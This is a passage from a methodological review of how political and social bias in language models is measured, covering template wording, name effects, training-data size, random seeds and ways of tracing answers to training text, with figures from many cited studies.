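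The subtraction fails if training on left and right text changes a model's tendency to agree by different amounts. Suppose posters on left-leaning forums write "I disagree with" more often than those on right-leaning forums. A model trained on their posts might then give "disagree" a higher probability after every statement. Switching every answer from strong agreement to strong disagreement would move the social score by 8.7 points and leave the economic score unchanged. There are hints of a large social shift with little economic change in the Reddit averages, and this pattern could therefore come from a change in the model's tendency to agree.

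Counting agreements separately for conservative and liberal statements would distinguish a real liberal shift from a change in how readily the model agrees with statements in general. A real liberal shift should lower agreement with the conservative statements and raise it with the liberal ones, while a change in the general tendency to agree would raise or lower both.

### Does the score matter outside the test?

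Feng and colleagues then trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for all five. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) in per cent. The hate-speech column covers the first of two data sets.

| Earlier training text | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
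| None added | 88.74 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 86.01 |

The overall differences are small for hate speech and larger for misinformation. Feng and colleagues put more weight on which groups were affected. The left-leaning versions were generally better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning ones at detecting it against dominant groups. For example, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 for hate speech against Black people and 86.2 for that against white people, while the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. One exception was hate speech against men, where the two right-leaning versions had the best and the worst score.

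When detecting misinformation, each side's versions were stricter about sources on the other side. Some of these comparisons seem to rest on very few items. For the conservative magazine *National Review*, three versions were correct on 90.00 per cent of the items they flagged, and the fourth on 81.82 per cent. These percentages match 9 out of 10 and 9 out of 11, so a single item could account for the difference.

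The experiment is good evidence that partisan training text can affect a later classifier, even when the text contains little open hatred. It is weaker evidence that the compass score predicts the effect. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by six points but changed its hate-speech accuracy by only 0.04 points and its misinformation accuracy by about one. Right-leaning news, which did not produce one of the large score shifts that Feng and colleagues singled out, lowered misinformation accuracy by 2.3 points. The text may have changed the score and the classifier separately.

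Debevc and colleagues tested the connection in another way, by instructing newer models to adopt political personas. These instructions could move one model's economic score from -2.73 to 6.94. Yet in hate-speech detection, the predicted probability of hate varied little between or within personas, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. Performance varied more clearly with the size of the model and the group under attack. On a small test of sentiment towards 30 debate topics, the political personas lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points on average, although a centrist persona lowered it by less than 3. This shows that a model's compass score can change a lot without a matching change in its practical decisions, but it doesn't overturn Feng and colleagues' results, because an instruction may work differently from further training.

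## How much does the answer depend on the template?

Feng and colleagues reworded prompts only for models that write replies, so their check does not show how much a masked model's answer depends on the sentence around the blank. In the Indian election study, the ratio of Modi's probability to Rahul Gandhi's was three times as high with "Vote for [blank]" as with "[blank] will win". Those two templates differ in meaning, but scores can also change a great deal when the meaning stays almost the same.

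### Why similar sentences get different scores

Grammar is one reason the answer depends on the template. "A is a [blank] politician" and "A is an [blank] politician" mean the same thing, but "corrupt" fits only after "a" and "honest" only after "an". The article alone will make A look corrupt in one template and honest in the other. "A is [blank]" allows both adjectives, but it also allows "a", "not" and "running", which take probability from both. A full stop after the blank also matters, because the missing word then has to end the sentence. Without the full stop, the sentence could continue, so "very" or a punctuation mark becomes plausible.

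These effects largely cancel when a researcher compares two politicians in the same template, because the article "a" lowers the probability of "honest" after both names, but they still affect claims about a single politician.

Another cause is that some phrasings are rare in the training text. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, argue that models do better with templates that resemble the text they learned from. They wrote at least five equivalent templates for each of 32 kinds of fact and tested two masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, and two models that can generate text, GPT-2 and BART. BERT's accuracy at identifying which language a person speaks ranged from 3.90 to 65.44 per cent, depending on the template. Its average accuracy across all kinds of fact was 23.45 per cent with the worst template for each and 46.73 per cent with the best. The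 ranking of the four models also changed with the template for 31 of the 32 kinds.

One news outlet may use a phrase often while another rarely does. The first outlet's model would then have learned from many examples of what follows the phrase, while the second outlet's model would have to rely on similar phrases and on the base model's pretraining. A difference between the models' answers might show only that one outlet uses the phrase more.

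### Names shared with famous people

A name in a template can lead a model to draw on coverage of a specific person, even when the sentence is about nobody in particular. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, sentences that ended in a first name and recorded the most probable next word.

| First name | After "A new report from CNN says that" | After "A newly published biography of" |
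|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 99% | Trump, 93% |
| Elizabeth | Warren, 90% | Taylor, 17% |
| Marco | Rubio, 98% | Polo, 68% |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 79% | Franklin, 61% |

The model gave "Trump" a probability of 34 per cent even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". So a template with only a first name may measure coverage of a senator, an actress or no one in particular, depending on the other words.

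Shwartz and colleagues also had the models continue "[name] is a" and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. For GPT2-XL, the average negative score was 0.546 for "Donald" and 0.331 across all names, a gap of almost three standard deviations. Several other politicians' first names were also among the ten most negative. But "Alice" had the highest negative score, 0.620, so an unusually negative score doesn't prove that training text about a politician caused it.

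Using surnames avoids part of this problem, but the form of a name also matters in masked models. BERT completed a sentence about the capital of "the U.S." with "Washington" and the same sentence about "America" with "Chicago". Cao and colleagues tried up to five names for each person, place or thing, and on average each model kept the same answer in fewer than 40 per cent of cases. "Biden", "Joe Biden" and "President Biden" may produce three different scores, especially if an outlet uses the title in formal reports and the surname alone in opinion columns.

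Name effects can also persist after further training. Shwartz and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa that had been further trained to answer questions. Swapping the two names in a short passage changed the larger version's answer in 9.8 per cent of cases, and in 34.6 per cent of those involving "Hillary". Another version, trained on a data set that uses names generically, changed its answer in only 2.5 per cent of cases.

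### One template and four rewordings

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh provide the most direct evidence on masked word prediction. They wrote four variants of Kurita and colleagues' template "[person] is [trait]" and calculated the log probability bias score for each trait with RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of traits more strongly associated with male words than with female ones.

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
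|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.74 | 21.10 |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.52 | 70.96 |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.09 | 2.74 |
| Mean of the four rewordings | 52.50 | 55.27 |

The means imply that the remaining two variants, "tends to be" and "is prone to being", averaged about 69 per cent for positive traits and 74 per cent for negative ones. Someone who used only "was" would report that RoBERTa links most traits with men, but with only "can be described as" they would report that it links nearly all of them with women.

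The rewordings are not perfect synonyms. "Was" can suggest that a person has died or changed, and "prone to" usually introduces something bad. Seshadri and colleagues had a small group of language-processing experts vote on the variants, but required only that the meanings be similar. Still, "can be described as" is probably the closest of the four to "is", and using it changed the result by 16 to 18 points.

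Counting only how many scores are above zero may also exaggerate the instability, since a small shift can change the sign of many scores. The study doesn't report the scores themselves, so readers can't tell how far they moved.

Rewording the template moved positive and negative traits together, so it changed the general tilt towards men or women much more than the difference between good and bad traits. That difference was 0.6 points with "is", -4.4 with "was" and 3.4 with "can be described as". A political probe that compares two politicians, or two attribute words, within each template should therefore be less sensitive to wording than one that reports a single level. But even this small difference changed sign, so a contrast needs to be large compared with such fluctuations before it means much.

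Seshadri and colleagues found similar problems in classifiers they built by fine-tuning RoBERTa on labelled examples. They reworded seven templates for testing sentiment classifiers in 40 ways, and 13 of the rewordings changed the conclusion about gender bias. Nine of these made a statistically significant bias disappear, and one reversed it. In another task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Changing the sentences from active to passive moved the gap between women and men in the share of neutral answers from -0.114 to 0.175.

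### Answers that hardly depend on the subject

A template can also produce much the same answer whatever name goes into it. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 masked models on facts, using both templates and naturally occurring sentences. Two data sets had the same facts in both forms. On one, average accuracy was 9.4 per cent with natural sentences and 2.5 per cent with templates. On the other, it was 21 per cent with natural sentences and 11 per cent with templates.

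The models repeated the same few answers more often with templates than with natural sentences, even when the subject changed. The models that repeated answers least also tended to score best. The choice of method also affected how the models ranked. On one data set, the smaller version of RoBERTa ranked twelfth of the 16 models with natural sentences and seventh with templates.

Natural sentences can give a model more context than templates do, so the drop in accuracy does not prove that templates hide knowledge. A template might read "Tan Jiexi (born [blank])", while the natural sentence adds the day and month of birth, the city and the singer's profession. These details can help a model guess an answer that it could not predict from the name alone. The repeated answers are more worrying for political probes. If a model fills "[politician] is [blank]" with nearly the same words for every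 politician, those words reflect the template rather than the politicians.

Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, measured how much of a result comes from the template by taking the profession out of it. They gave generative GPT-2 models templates such as "The metalsmith said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For the large GPT-2, the average gap was 0.175. When they replaced the profession with "person", the gap was still 0.131, so about three quarters of the apparent bias about professions was present without any profession. When they deleted the noun altogether, the gap was 0.059.

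The choice of verb also had a large effect, although its size depends on how one calculates the score. These are averages over all professions:

| Template | Gap between P(he) and P(she) | P(he) / P(she) |
|---|---|---|
| The [profession] wanted that | 0.006 | 1.98 |
| The [profession] desired that | 0.040 | 2.37 |
| The [profession] cried because | 0.083 | 1.52 |
| The [profession] drove because | 0.266 | 4.00 |

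The gap between the two pronoun probabilities is almost seven times as large with "desired" as with "wanted", but the ratio is only a fifth larger. Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger because "desired" is a more powerful and masculine word. A simpler explanation is that English sentences seldom continue with a pronoun after "wanted that", so both probabilities are tiny, and so is the gap. The ratio removes this effect, as the log ratio does for "honest" and "corrupt". It does not remove the difference between "cried" and "drove", which probably reflects stereotypes about crying and driving more than anything about the professions.

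### Groups that usually go unnamed

A template that names every group in the same way produces ordinary sentences for some groups and odd ones for others, because writers tend to leave the default group unsaid. American writers, for example, often mention that a chief executive is a woman or that a president is Black, but seldom that one is a man or White. Linguists call the categories that writers mention "marked" and the defaults "unmarked".

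Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found a pattern that may result from this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and several generative models, including Llama and Mistral, to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Then they inserted the names of six racial groups into templates and calculated how often the models mistook a positive or neutral sentence for a negative one:

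gap(group) = error rate(group) - mean error rate over all six groups

On a set of templates with positive, neutral and negative sentences, most models made this error significantly more often when the text named White people. All of them were also less likely to misread neutral or negative text about White people as positive. Generative models showed a similar pattern when the researchers simply asked them for the sentiment, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that GPT-3's developers also found lower sentiment scores for text that named White people.

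Kohankhaki and colleagues think it more likely that the models handle phrases such as "White cartoonist" badly because they are so rare in the training text than that the models are prejudiced against White people, as the results would imply if taken literally. They found similar irregularities for the unmarked groups in gender and sexuality, which fits this explanation. It remains a conjecture, because a proper test would require training a large model from scratch on text that marks all groups consistently. The effect also varied between models. Averaged over three sets of templates, the error rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by about 20 percentage points for the larger RoBERTa and by 2 for Llama-3.

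This study did not test party labels or blanks, so applying its findings to political probes is an inference. American news reports usually give a politician's party, which might make both labels equally ordinary. But a conservative site might write "the Democratic mayor" in stories about crime and just "the mayor" when the mayor is a Republican. For a model fine-tuned on that site, "The Republican mayor is [blank]" would be unusual, and the model's odd predictions could look like hostility to Republicans. A researcher could count how often the text uses each label and compare the labelled template with "The mayor is [blank]". The unlabelled template is an imperfect baseline because it would cover mayors of both parties.

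### Signs that a test is under way

The wording of a template can also resemble a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied this in six generative models with training in following instructions. They described people by physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Some prompts included an instruction, some mentioned gender, and some did both or neither. The researchers measured the change between two prompts as follows:

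shift = ½ Σ |P₁(pronoun) - P₂(pronoun)|, where the sum runs over the three pronouns.

A shift of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means all the probability moved to other pronouns. For most models, the average shift was about 0.5. Mentioning gender generally had a stronger effect than adding an instruction. Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more probable and "he" less so.

Part of this shift may come from the change in wording, since "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind" is a narrower request than "The word that immediately comes to mind". The answer options also differ in the published list of prompts, where the multiple-choice version without a gender cue offers "He" and "She", while the version with the cue offers "He" and "They". That difference alone could raise the share of "they".

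In a second, cleaner experiment, Gao and Kreiss took an existing test and added only the words "Gender Bias Test:" at the start. In this test, Flan-T5, another family of generative models, chooses between completions about women and men. On one set of questions, the largest model's bias score fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and a smaller model's went from 0.42 to -0.10, reversing the direction of the bias.

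The models could react this way simply because text that looks like a bias test tends to contain different words from other text, and the researchers do not conclude that the models know they are taking a test. A masked model could therefore react to such cues even without training to follow instructions. Feng and colleagues used the prompt "Please respond to the following statement" with BERT. It resembles a questionnaire, so the model may predict what people write in and about questionnaires. No study described here has tested whether this happens in a masked political probe.

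### Which remedies help?

Using many templates is the most obvious remedy. Cao and colleagues put it in terms of causal inference, treating the template as something that distorts the link between a model and its score. Their correction averages over templates:

corrected score = Σ P(t) × score(t), where the sum runs over every template t.

Researchers have to choose P(t), the weight of each template. With equal weights, Seshadri and colleagues' four rewordings average 52.5 per cent for positive traits. Dropping the "can be described as" rewording raises the average to 68.0 per cent. The four results have a standard deviation of 34.5 points, and the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of templates. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would therefore take about 48 independent templates. Minor variations on one sentence are not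 independent, so 48 of them would reduce the error by less. Averaging also does not remove a fault that all the templates share, such as naming a group that usually goes unnamed.

Sentences from real news are more varied and closer to what the models learned from. However, they have problems of their own:

- They contain clues. A sentence about an impeachment suits some politicians far better than others, and swapping in another name can make it false or absurd.
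- The model may have seen them. Shaier and colleagues avoided this in their own biomedical data set by taking sentences from abstracts published after the models' training. A study of news outlets could use articles published after the end of its training text.
- Editing them brings back the researcher's choices. Alnegheimish and colleagues shortened Wikipedia sentences and added a word such as "where" to prompt a pronoun. Kohankhaki and colleagues then inserted racial groups into the same collection, producing sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", and again found an anomaly for White people.

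A smaller score with natural sentences is not necessarily more accurate. For the large GPT-2, the gap between "he" and "she" was 0.038 with Wikipedia sentences and 0.175 with templates. But replacing the profession with "person" in the Wikipedia sentences raised the gap to 0.050, so those sentences did not isolate the effect of the profession either. Alnegheimish and colleagues warn that it would be risky to call either method more accurate.

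Automatic search works well for facts because a program can try many templates and keep those that produce the most correct answers. A political blank has no correct answer, so the search needs another criterion. If the program looks for the templates that separate two outlets most, it will find a difference even between two random halves of the same newspaper. Guo and colleagues avoid this in their automatic templates by using word pairs that all outlets print, though that has the drawbacks described earlier.

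Choosing a template by hand can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher expects outlet X to be kinder to a politician than outlet Y, tries 20 templates and reports the one that shows this most clearly. The researcher might take the match with expectations as a sign that the template works. If there is no real difference between the outlets, but wording alone moves the gap in log ratios up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 20 independent results will on average be about 0.93 in the expected direction. The ratio of "honest" to "corrupt" would then appear about 2.5 times as high for X as for Y. This result cannot count as evidence for the expectation, because the researcher would not have reported a template that didn't match it.

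Researchers need to discard bad templates, such as those that mostly produce punctuation. They can test each template on the base model before looking at any outlet's results, judging only whether the answers are grammatical and on topic. A template that passes should stay in the study even if its results are inconvenient.

Gao and Kreiss recommend using diverse prompts and reporting the range of results, which takes little extra work once a researcher has run several templates. A reader who sees that politician A scored closer to "honest" than B in 19 of 20 templates learns much more than from the average alone. If the count is 11 of 20, the average may depend on which templates the researcher happened to write. The range is informative only if the templates differ in grammar, tense and the form of the name. Twenty versions of "[name] is [blank]" with different punctuation could agree closely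 and all be wrong for the same reason.

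## How much of the answer comes from the text under study?

A probe can give the same answer in twenty different templates and still be wrong about the source, because a fine-tuned model draws on the old text from its pretraining as well as the new text under study. A rough way to picture the result is as a mixture:

P(word) = (1 - m) × P(word | old text) + m × P(word | new text)

The share m lies between 0 and 1 and varies by phrase within a model. It should be close to 1 for phrases that the new text uses constantly and close to 0 for phrases it never uses. m is a simplification, because fine-tuning does not actually average two sets of probabilities.

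### What the base model still supplies

Fine-tuning on Indian news comments changed BERT's top prediction for "[blank] Gandhi" from "Indira" to "Rahul". Palakodety and colleagues also used Petroni and colleagues' fact templates to check how much BERT retained from its original training. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct.

| Facts tested | Base model | After national channels' comments | After all channels' comments |
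|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 40.17 | 37.79 | 37.01 |
| Place of death | 24.57 | 19.88 | 18.40 |
| Year of birth | 3.34 | 2.90 | 2.36 |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 12.71 | 10.55 | 10.85 |
| Reading-test questions (SQuAD) | 13.11 | 7.5 | 10.16 |

Most of the birthplaces were retained, presumably because people arguing about an election seldom mention where a foreign composer was born. Earlier associations could also persist for a politician whom an outlet rarely covers. The outlet's model will still complete a sentence about her, but the words may come from Wikipedia rather than the outlet's articles.

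New text can also change a model's answers to questions the text does not address. When asked for a year of birth, the fine-tuned model often predicted 1947, the year of India's independence, regardless of the person. The base model had little information for answering these questions, so a year that was common in the comments could easily become the prediction. Similarly, the answer for an obscure politician may reflect what an outlet writes about politicians in general. A simple check is to put an invented surname in the same template. If the model predicts nearly the same words for the invented senator as for the real one, the answer contains little information about the real one.

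Fine-tuning hardly changes the predictions for some blanks. When Guo and colleagues hid the word "the" in "the affordable care act", every outlet's model gave it a probability above 0.99. Their templates worked best where opinion could affect the missing word. For a sentence about Donald Trump's promise of "very [blank] health care", the models for Fox News and Breitbart tended to predict positive words such as "effective", while those for CNN and the *New York Times* predicted both "affordable" and "expensive".

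### When the amount of text looks like slant

The outlets in that study contributed very different amounts of text. On climate change, the *New York Times* had 3,113 training paragraphs and NPR had 15,260. Training ran through each outlet's paragraphs ten times in batches of 16, so it updated the *New York Times* model about 1,900 times and the NPR model about 9,500 times.

The mixture formula shows how this can imitate slant. Suppose two outlets use "corrupt" equally often, so that it would have a probability of 0.010 at some blank if only their own text counted. The old text gives it 0.002. If m is 0.2 for the outlet with less text and 0.8 for the one with more, the models' probabilities are:

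less text: 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.0036

more text: 0.2 × 0.002 + 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.0084

The second outlet seems more than twice as likely to use the word, although both outlets write alike. Dividing both scores by the base model's 0.002 gives 1.8 and 4.2, which have the same ratio as before, so this kind of normalisation does not help.

In *Polling Latent Opinions*, Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of size on a small GPT-2 model. They fine-tuned it on lines of star ratings and votes from the review site Yelp, had it generate new lines, and correlated the statistics of the generated lines with those of the real ones.

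| Lines of training text | Correlation with the real data |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.36 |
| 12,000 | 0.62 |
| 25,000 | 0.86 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 |
| 200,000 | 0.98 |

A line of ratings is much simpler than a news paragraph, so these thresholds won't carry over exactly. But the outlets' collections have roughly 2,700 to 17,300 paragraphs per topic, and at similar sizes the amount of text made a large difference to GPT-2.

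In the outlet study, the amount of text from each outlet also correlates with its politics. Among the five outlets that the students rated, the *Wall Street Journal* had 4,914 paragraphs on climate change, Breitbart 8,267, Fox News 8,487, CBS 11,515 and CNN 12,587. A measure that detected only the amount of text would therefore place Breitbart next to Fox News and CBS next to CNN, much as a measure of politics would. On four of the five topics, the *Wall Street Journal*, Breitbart and Fox News all had less text than CBS and CNN. This could explain some of the probe's agreement with the students. Calculating Kendall's tau between the students' ratings and a ranking of the outlets by differences in their paragraph counts would show how much agreement the amount of text alone can produce.

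Giving every model the same number of training steps causes a different imbalance. Palakodety and colleagues used 20,000 steps of 16 sequences each, or 320,000 sequences in all. If each sequence held one comment, the model for the national channels was trained on only about a fifth of its 1.5 million comments. With the same settings, a model for an average week would have been trained on each comment more than twice.

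Equal sampling holds the amount of text and the length of training constant across outlets. A researcher could draw 3,000 paragraphs from every outlet, or better, the same number of words, and train each model for the same number of steps. Repeating the draw would show whether the result depends on which paragraphs were chosen. But 3,000 paragraphs may leave every model close to the base model and hide real differences. To see how much the amount of text matters, the researcher could train separate models on 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 NPR paragraphs. If these models are as far from one another as the NPR model is from the *New York Times* model, that distance is not evidence of slant.

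### Equal amounts of different news

Samples of equal size can still cover different events. One outlet's articles on the Affordable Care Act might date mostly from 2013, when the government's insurance website failed at its launch, and another's from 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal the law. Models trained on these samples would predict different words even if the two outlets had covered each event identically. In the Indian comments, talk of war with Pakistan changed the predictions within a week.

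Topic labels are too broad for comparing wording, because "climate change" includes both research on glaciers and disputes over petrol taxes. Matching articles by event and week gives a fairer comparison, but it also removes each outlet's choice of what to cover, which may be the source of the slant. Running the probe on both matched and unmatched articles would separate the effects of wording and coverage, since any difference that disappears after matching probably came from the choice or timing of stories.

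Two newspapers that print the same Associated Press reports will look alike, however differently their own journalists write. Deleting near-identical paragraphs that appear in several outlets leaves mostly each outlet's own writing, but a researcher who wants to describe what readers saw should keep those paragraphs.

Quotations pose a similar choice, because the model learns from a quoted insult as readily as from a reporter's own words. A program can replace everything inside quotation marks with a neutral placeholder, but it will miss paraphrases and remove scare quotes, as in "so-called 'death tax'", where the marks express the outlet's attitude. Any difference that remains after the replacement doesn't depend on the quoted words, though one that disappears may still reflect slant in whom the outlet quotes.

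### Chance in training

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, tested how much random choices in training can change a bias score. They pretrained five copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds and scored each on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

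For stereotypes about religion, the smaller BERT averaged 68.9, with a standard deviation of 8.0 between copies. For race it averaged 54.4, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so one copy could look neutral and another clearly biased. The overall score was steadier, with a standard deviation of 2.8. This matters for political probes because a claim about one politician is more like a score for one category than an overall average. The copies were almost equally good at ordinary tasks, such as classifying sentiment, where their accuracy varied by only 0.3 points, so good performance does not guarantee stable bias scores.

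Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT in *The MultiBERTs*, each trained from different starting weights and with the training text in a different order. They used each copy to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how closely the systems' gender bias for each occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across copies, while accuracy stayed near 62.6 per cent.

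These figures come from repeated pretraining. News outlets' models usually start from the same base model and share its quirks, so the distances between them probably vary less, though fine-tuning adds chance differences of its own. If a score has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two outlets' average scores over n runs each has a standard deviation of

s × √(2/n)

With the 8.0 points from the religion test, that is 11.3 points for one run per outlet and 5.1 for five.

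Sellam and colleagues also showed how to detect a change despite this noise. They trained each of the 25 copies further on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Although these ranges overlap, comparing each copy with its own later version showed a clear average drop, from 0.42 to 0.26. A study of news outlets could similarly fine-tune several of the 25 copies on each outlet's text, then compare outlets only between models that started from the same copy.

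The choice of test items also adds uncertainty. The team's method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly draws random sets of both training runs and test items, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. In another of their comparisons, the chance of seeing no improvement (the p-value) was 0.005 when they varied only the training runs but 0.132 when they also varied the occupations. In a political probe, the templates and attribute words take the place of the occupations, so using ten training runs with one template could make a result look far more certain than it is.

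### Does fine-tuning keep opinions in proportion?

Even a stable model trained on a balanced sample may not return opinions in the proportions people expressed them in. Susaiyah, Pandya and Härmä (2023), in *Opinion Mining Using Population-Tuned Generative Language Models*, tested this by planting opinions that no base model could have learned elsewhere. They took about 300,000 restaurant reviews and replaced the foods with company names in positive reviews, so that one praised a bank for being juicy, and with US city names in negative reviews. They also made versions in which only some reviews followed this rule, and fine-tuned three generative models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT) on each version.

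In the strictest version, every positive review was about a company and every negative one about a city. The table shows how often each kind of name appeared when OPT continued a prompt 1,000 times.

| Prompt | Companies | Cities | Share of the expected kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like very much | 250 | 121 | 67% |
| we just love | 292 | 142 | 67% |
| it is so delicious | 335 | 94 | 78% |
| it is really bad | 29 | 759 | 96% |
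| that makes me sick | 68 | 367 | 84% |
| awful stuff | 139 | 541 | 80% |

The untuned OPT produced at most ten such names per prompt, so the fine-tuned model clearly learned the planted opinions, but it reproduced them in a weaker form. None of the praise in the training text went to cities, yet reading the first row as a poll would suggest that a third of it did. Part of this difference may not be a distortion, because a continuation can begin with praise and end with a complaint.

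Susaiyah and colleagues then compared the planted proportions with the average sentiment of the generated text. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.99 for companies named in the training text and -0.76 to -0.91 for cities, where a negative correlation was expected because the reviews got worse as the planted share rose. The researchers describe the models as reproducing polarisation "proportionally", but a high correlation requires only a straight-line relationship. A model that returned a tenth of every planted change would have a correlation of 1, so the result supports using the models to rank sources by opinion much more than using them to estimate percentages.

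They had also kept a fifth of the names out of the training text. The planted praise spread to unseen companies, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89, but for unseen cities the correlations were 0.49 to 0.72 in the wrong direction. They suggest that the training text contained unequal numbers of the two kinds of name and that GPT-2 had learned too little about many of the cities. Whatever the reason, a model may extend an opinion to some names absent from the new text and not to others, and a researcher who had not planted the opinions could not tell which names were affected.

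Feldman and colleagues found that a model can reproduce the overall proportions in its training text and still be wrong on a specific question. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50,000 restaurant reviews, the distribution of its generated star ratings had a 0.996 correlation with the real distribution. When they started reviews with "No vegetarian options", the correlation was -0.63, because the real reviews with that phrase were mostly negative and the generated ones were mostly positive. The comparison used few real reviews, apparently about 75. But GPT-2 also tended to produce four-star reviews before fine-tuning, which suggests that the positive tone came from pretraining. Training on equal numbers of reviews for each star rating did not remove it.

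The sentiment did match closely after fine-tuning a separate model for each star rating, with a correlation of 0.9997. But this method needs labels supplied by the reviewers, and political comments rarely come with any. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues avoid inferring proportions from ordinary text by training models on how people answered 3,362 survey questions, which puts the proportions in the training data.

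All these experiments used models that generate text, so a masked model's proportions could be better or worse. The planted-opinion test would be easy to adapt. Researchers could replace politicians' names in real articles with invented ones, attach "honest" or "corrupt" to them in known proportions, and check the association scores.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

A more direct approach is to look for the sentences that produced an answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, examined how much BERT's answers depend on which words appear together. In the training text, for example, the browser Safari appeared in the same sentence as "Apple" 269 times and "Google" 256 times. If BERT relies on such counts, it should favour "Apple" even in a template such as "Safari was sold to [blank]",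 where knowing that Apple developed Safari doesn't help.

The team compared how often the model predicted the word that appears most often with a name in the training text and how often it predicted the second most frequent one, holding other influences as constant as it could. Ranking first raised a word's chance of being predicted by 18.5 percentage points for BERT. The average over the 25 MultiBERTs was 17.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the effect varies little with the seed. Whether the complete sentence had appeared in the training text mattered much less, at 3.0 points for BERT.

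In political coverage, a prosecutor who spends a year convicting corrupt officials will appear near "corrupt" about as often as the officials do. Elazar and colleagues did not test attribute words, but if the pattern also holds for them, a probe could give the prosecutor and the officials similar scores.

RoBERTa behaved differently. In a version that the team trained on BERT's text, the word that appeared most often with the name had an effect of 5.8 points, while the word that most often filled the same template had an effect of 16.6. A RoBERTa probe may therefore reflect what usually follows "is" more than it reflects the politician. Effects also varied by subject. In BERT-type models, the effect of the word most often found with a name was almost zero for occupations and about 58 points for manufacturers.

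The estimates are observational because retraining BERT on altered text would have taken too much computation. They are valid only if the team accounted for everything that affects both the word counts and the predictions, an assumption the team calls strong and untestable. Reassuringly, the words that appear with a name had almost no effect in models with random, untrained weights.

Later work has extended this kind of tracing to political positions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of generative models whose training text is public. Classifiers labelled sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by factors of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the balance of support in the documents correlated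 at 0.88 with the models' positions.

If that correlation is based on eight points, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation also can't establish cause, and the positions in the different training collections were so similar that each model might have matched another model's text nearly as well as its own. Still, the finding is a good reason to suspect that a base model's own political leaning affects the results of any probe that uses it.

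Researchers who fine-tune a small model can test whether "corrupt" comes from reports of one trial by deleting those reports, fine-tuning again and comparing the results. The same test on BERT's pretraining would take too much computing. Researchers should also delete the same number of random paragraphs in a separate run, because any deletion changes the amount of text. Palakodety and colleagues did something similar when they removed "vote for Modi", but without the random deletion.

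### Comparisons that catch several errors at once

The easiest control is to run every template on the base model as well. If the base model gives the same answer with a similar probability, the answer is not evidence about the outlet. If the answer has changed, a comparison with a model trained on all outlets together can show whether the change is common to news in general.

The shared model needs equal amounts of text from each outlet, but on the Affordable Care Act, CNN supplied 17 per cent of the paragraphs and the *Wall Street Journal* 3 per cent. Leaving out the outlet under study keeps its slant out of the shared model. Otherwise, dividing by that model would cancel part of the slant being measured.

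Neither control shows how large a difference can arise without any slant. To estimate this, a researcher could pool all the paragraphs, assign them at random to ten imaginary outlets of the same sizes as the real ones, and run the whole probe on them. Any distances between the imaginary outlets must come from the amount of text and from chance. Repeating this 20 times would give a range of distances for each pair, and the distance between two real outlets would have to fall well outside their range for them to count as different. Assigning whole articles instead of single paragraphs would be better, since paragraphs from the same article resemble each other.

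Ten outlets and 20 deals require 200 fine-tuned models per topic. Feldman and colleagues needed two to three hours for each of their 48 models on a single graphics card. At that rate, the whole test would take about three weeks on 2022 hardware.

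## Do other ways of measuring slant work better?

Three weeks of computing per topic is hard to justify if a simpler method works better. Researchers have also measured partisan differences by having models write whole sentences, by counting phrases, by classifying or rating articles, and by examining a model's internal activations. No study described here tried a masked probe and all of these methods on the same text, so this section can only compare what each one measures and how its developers checked it.

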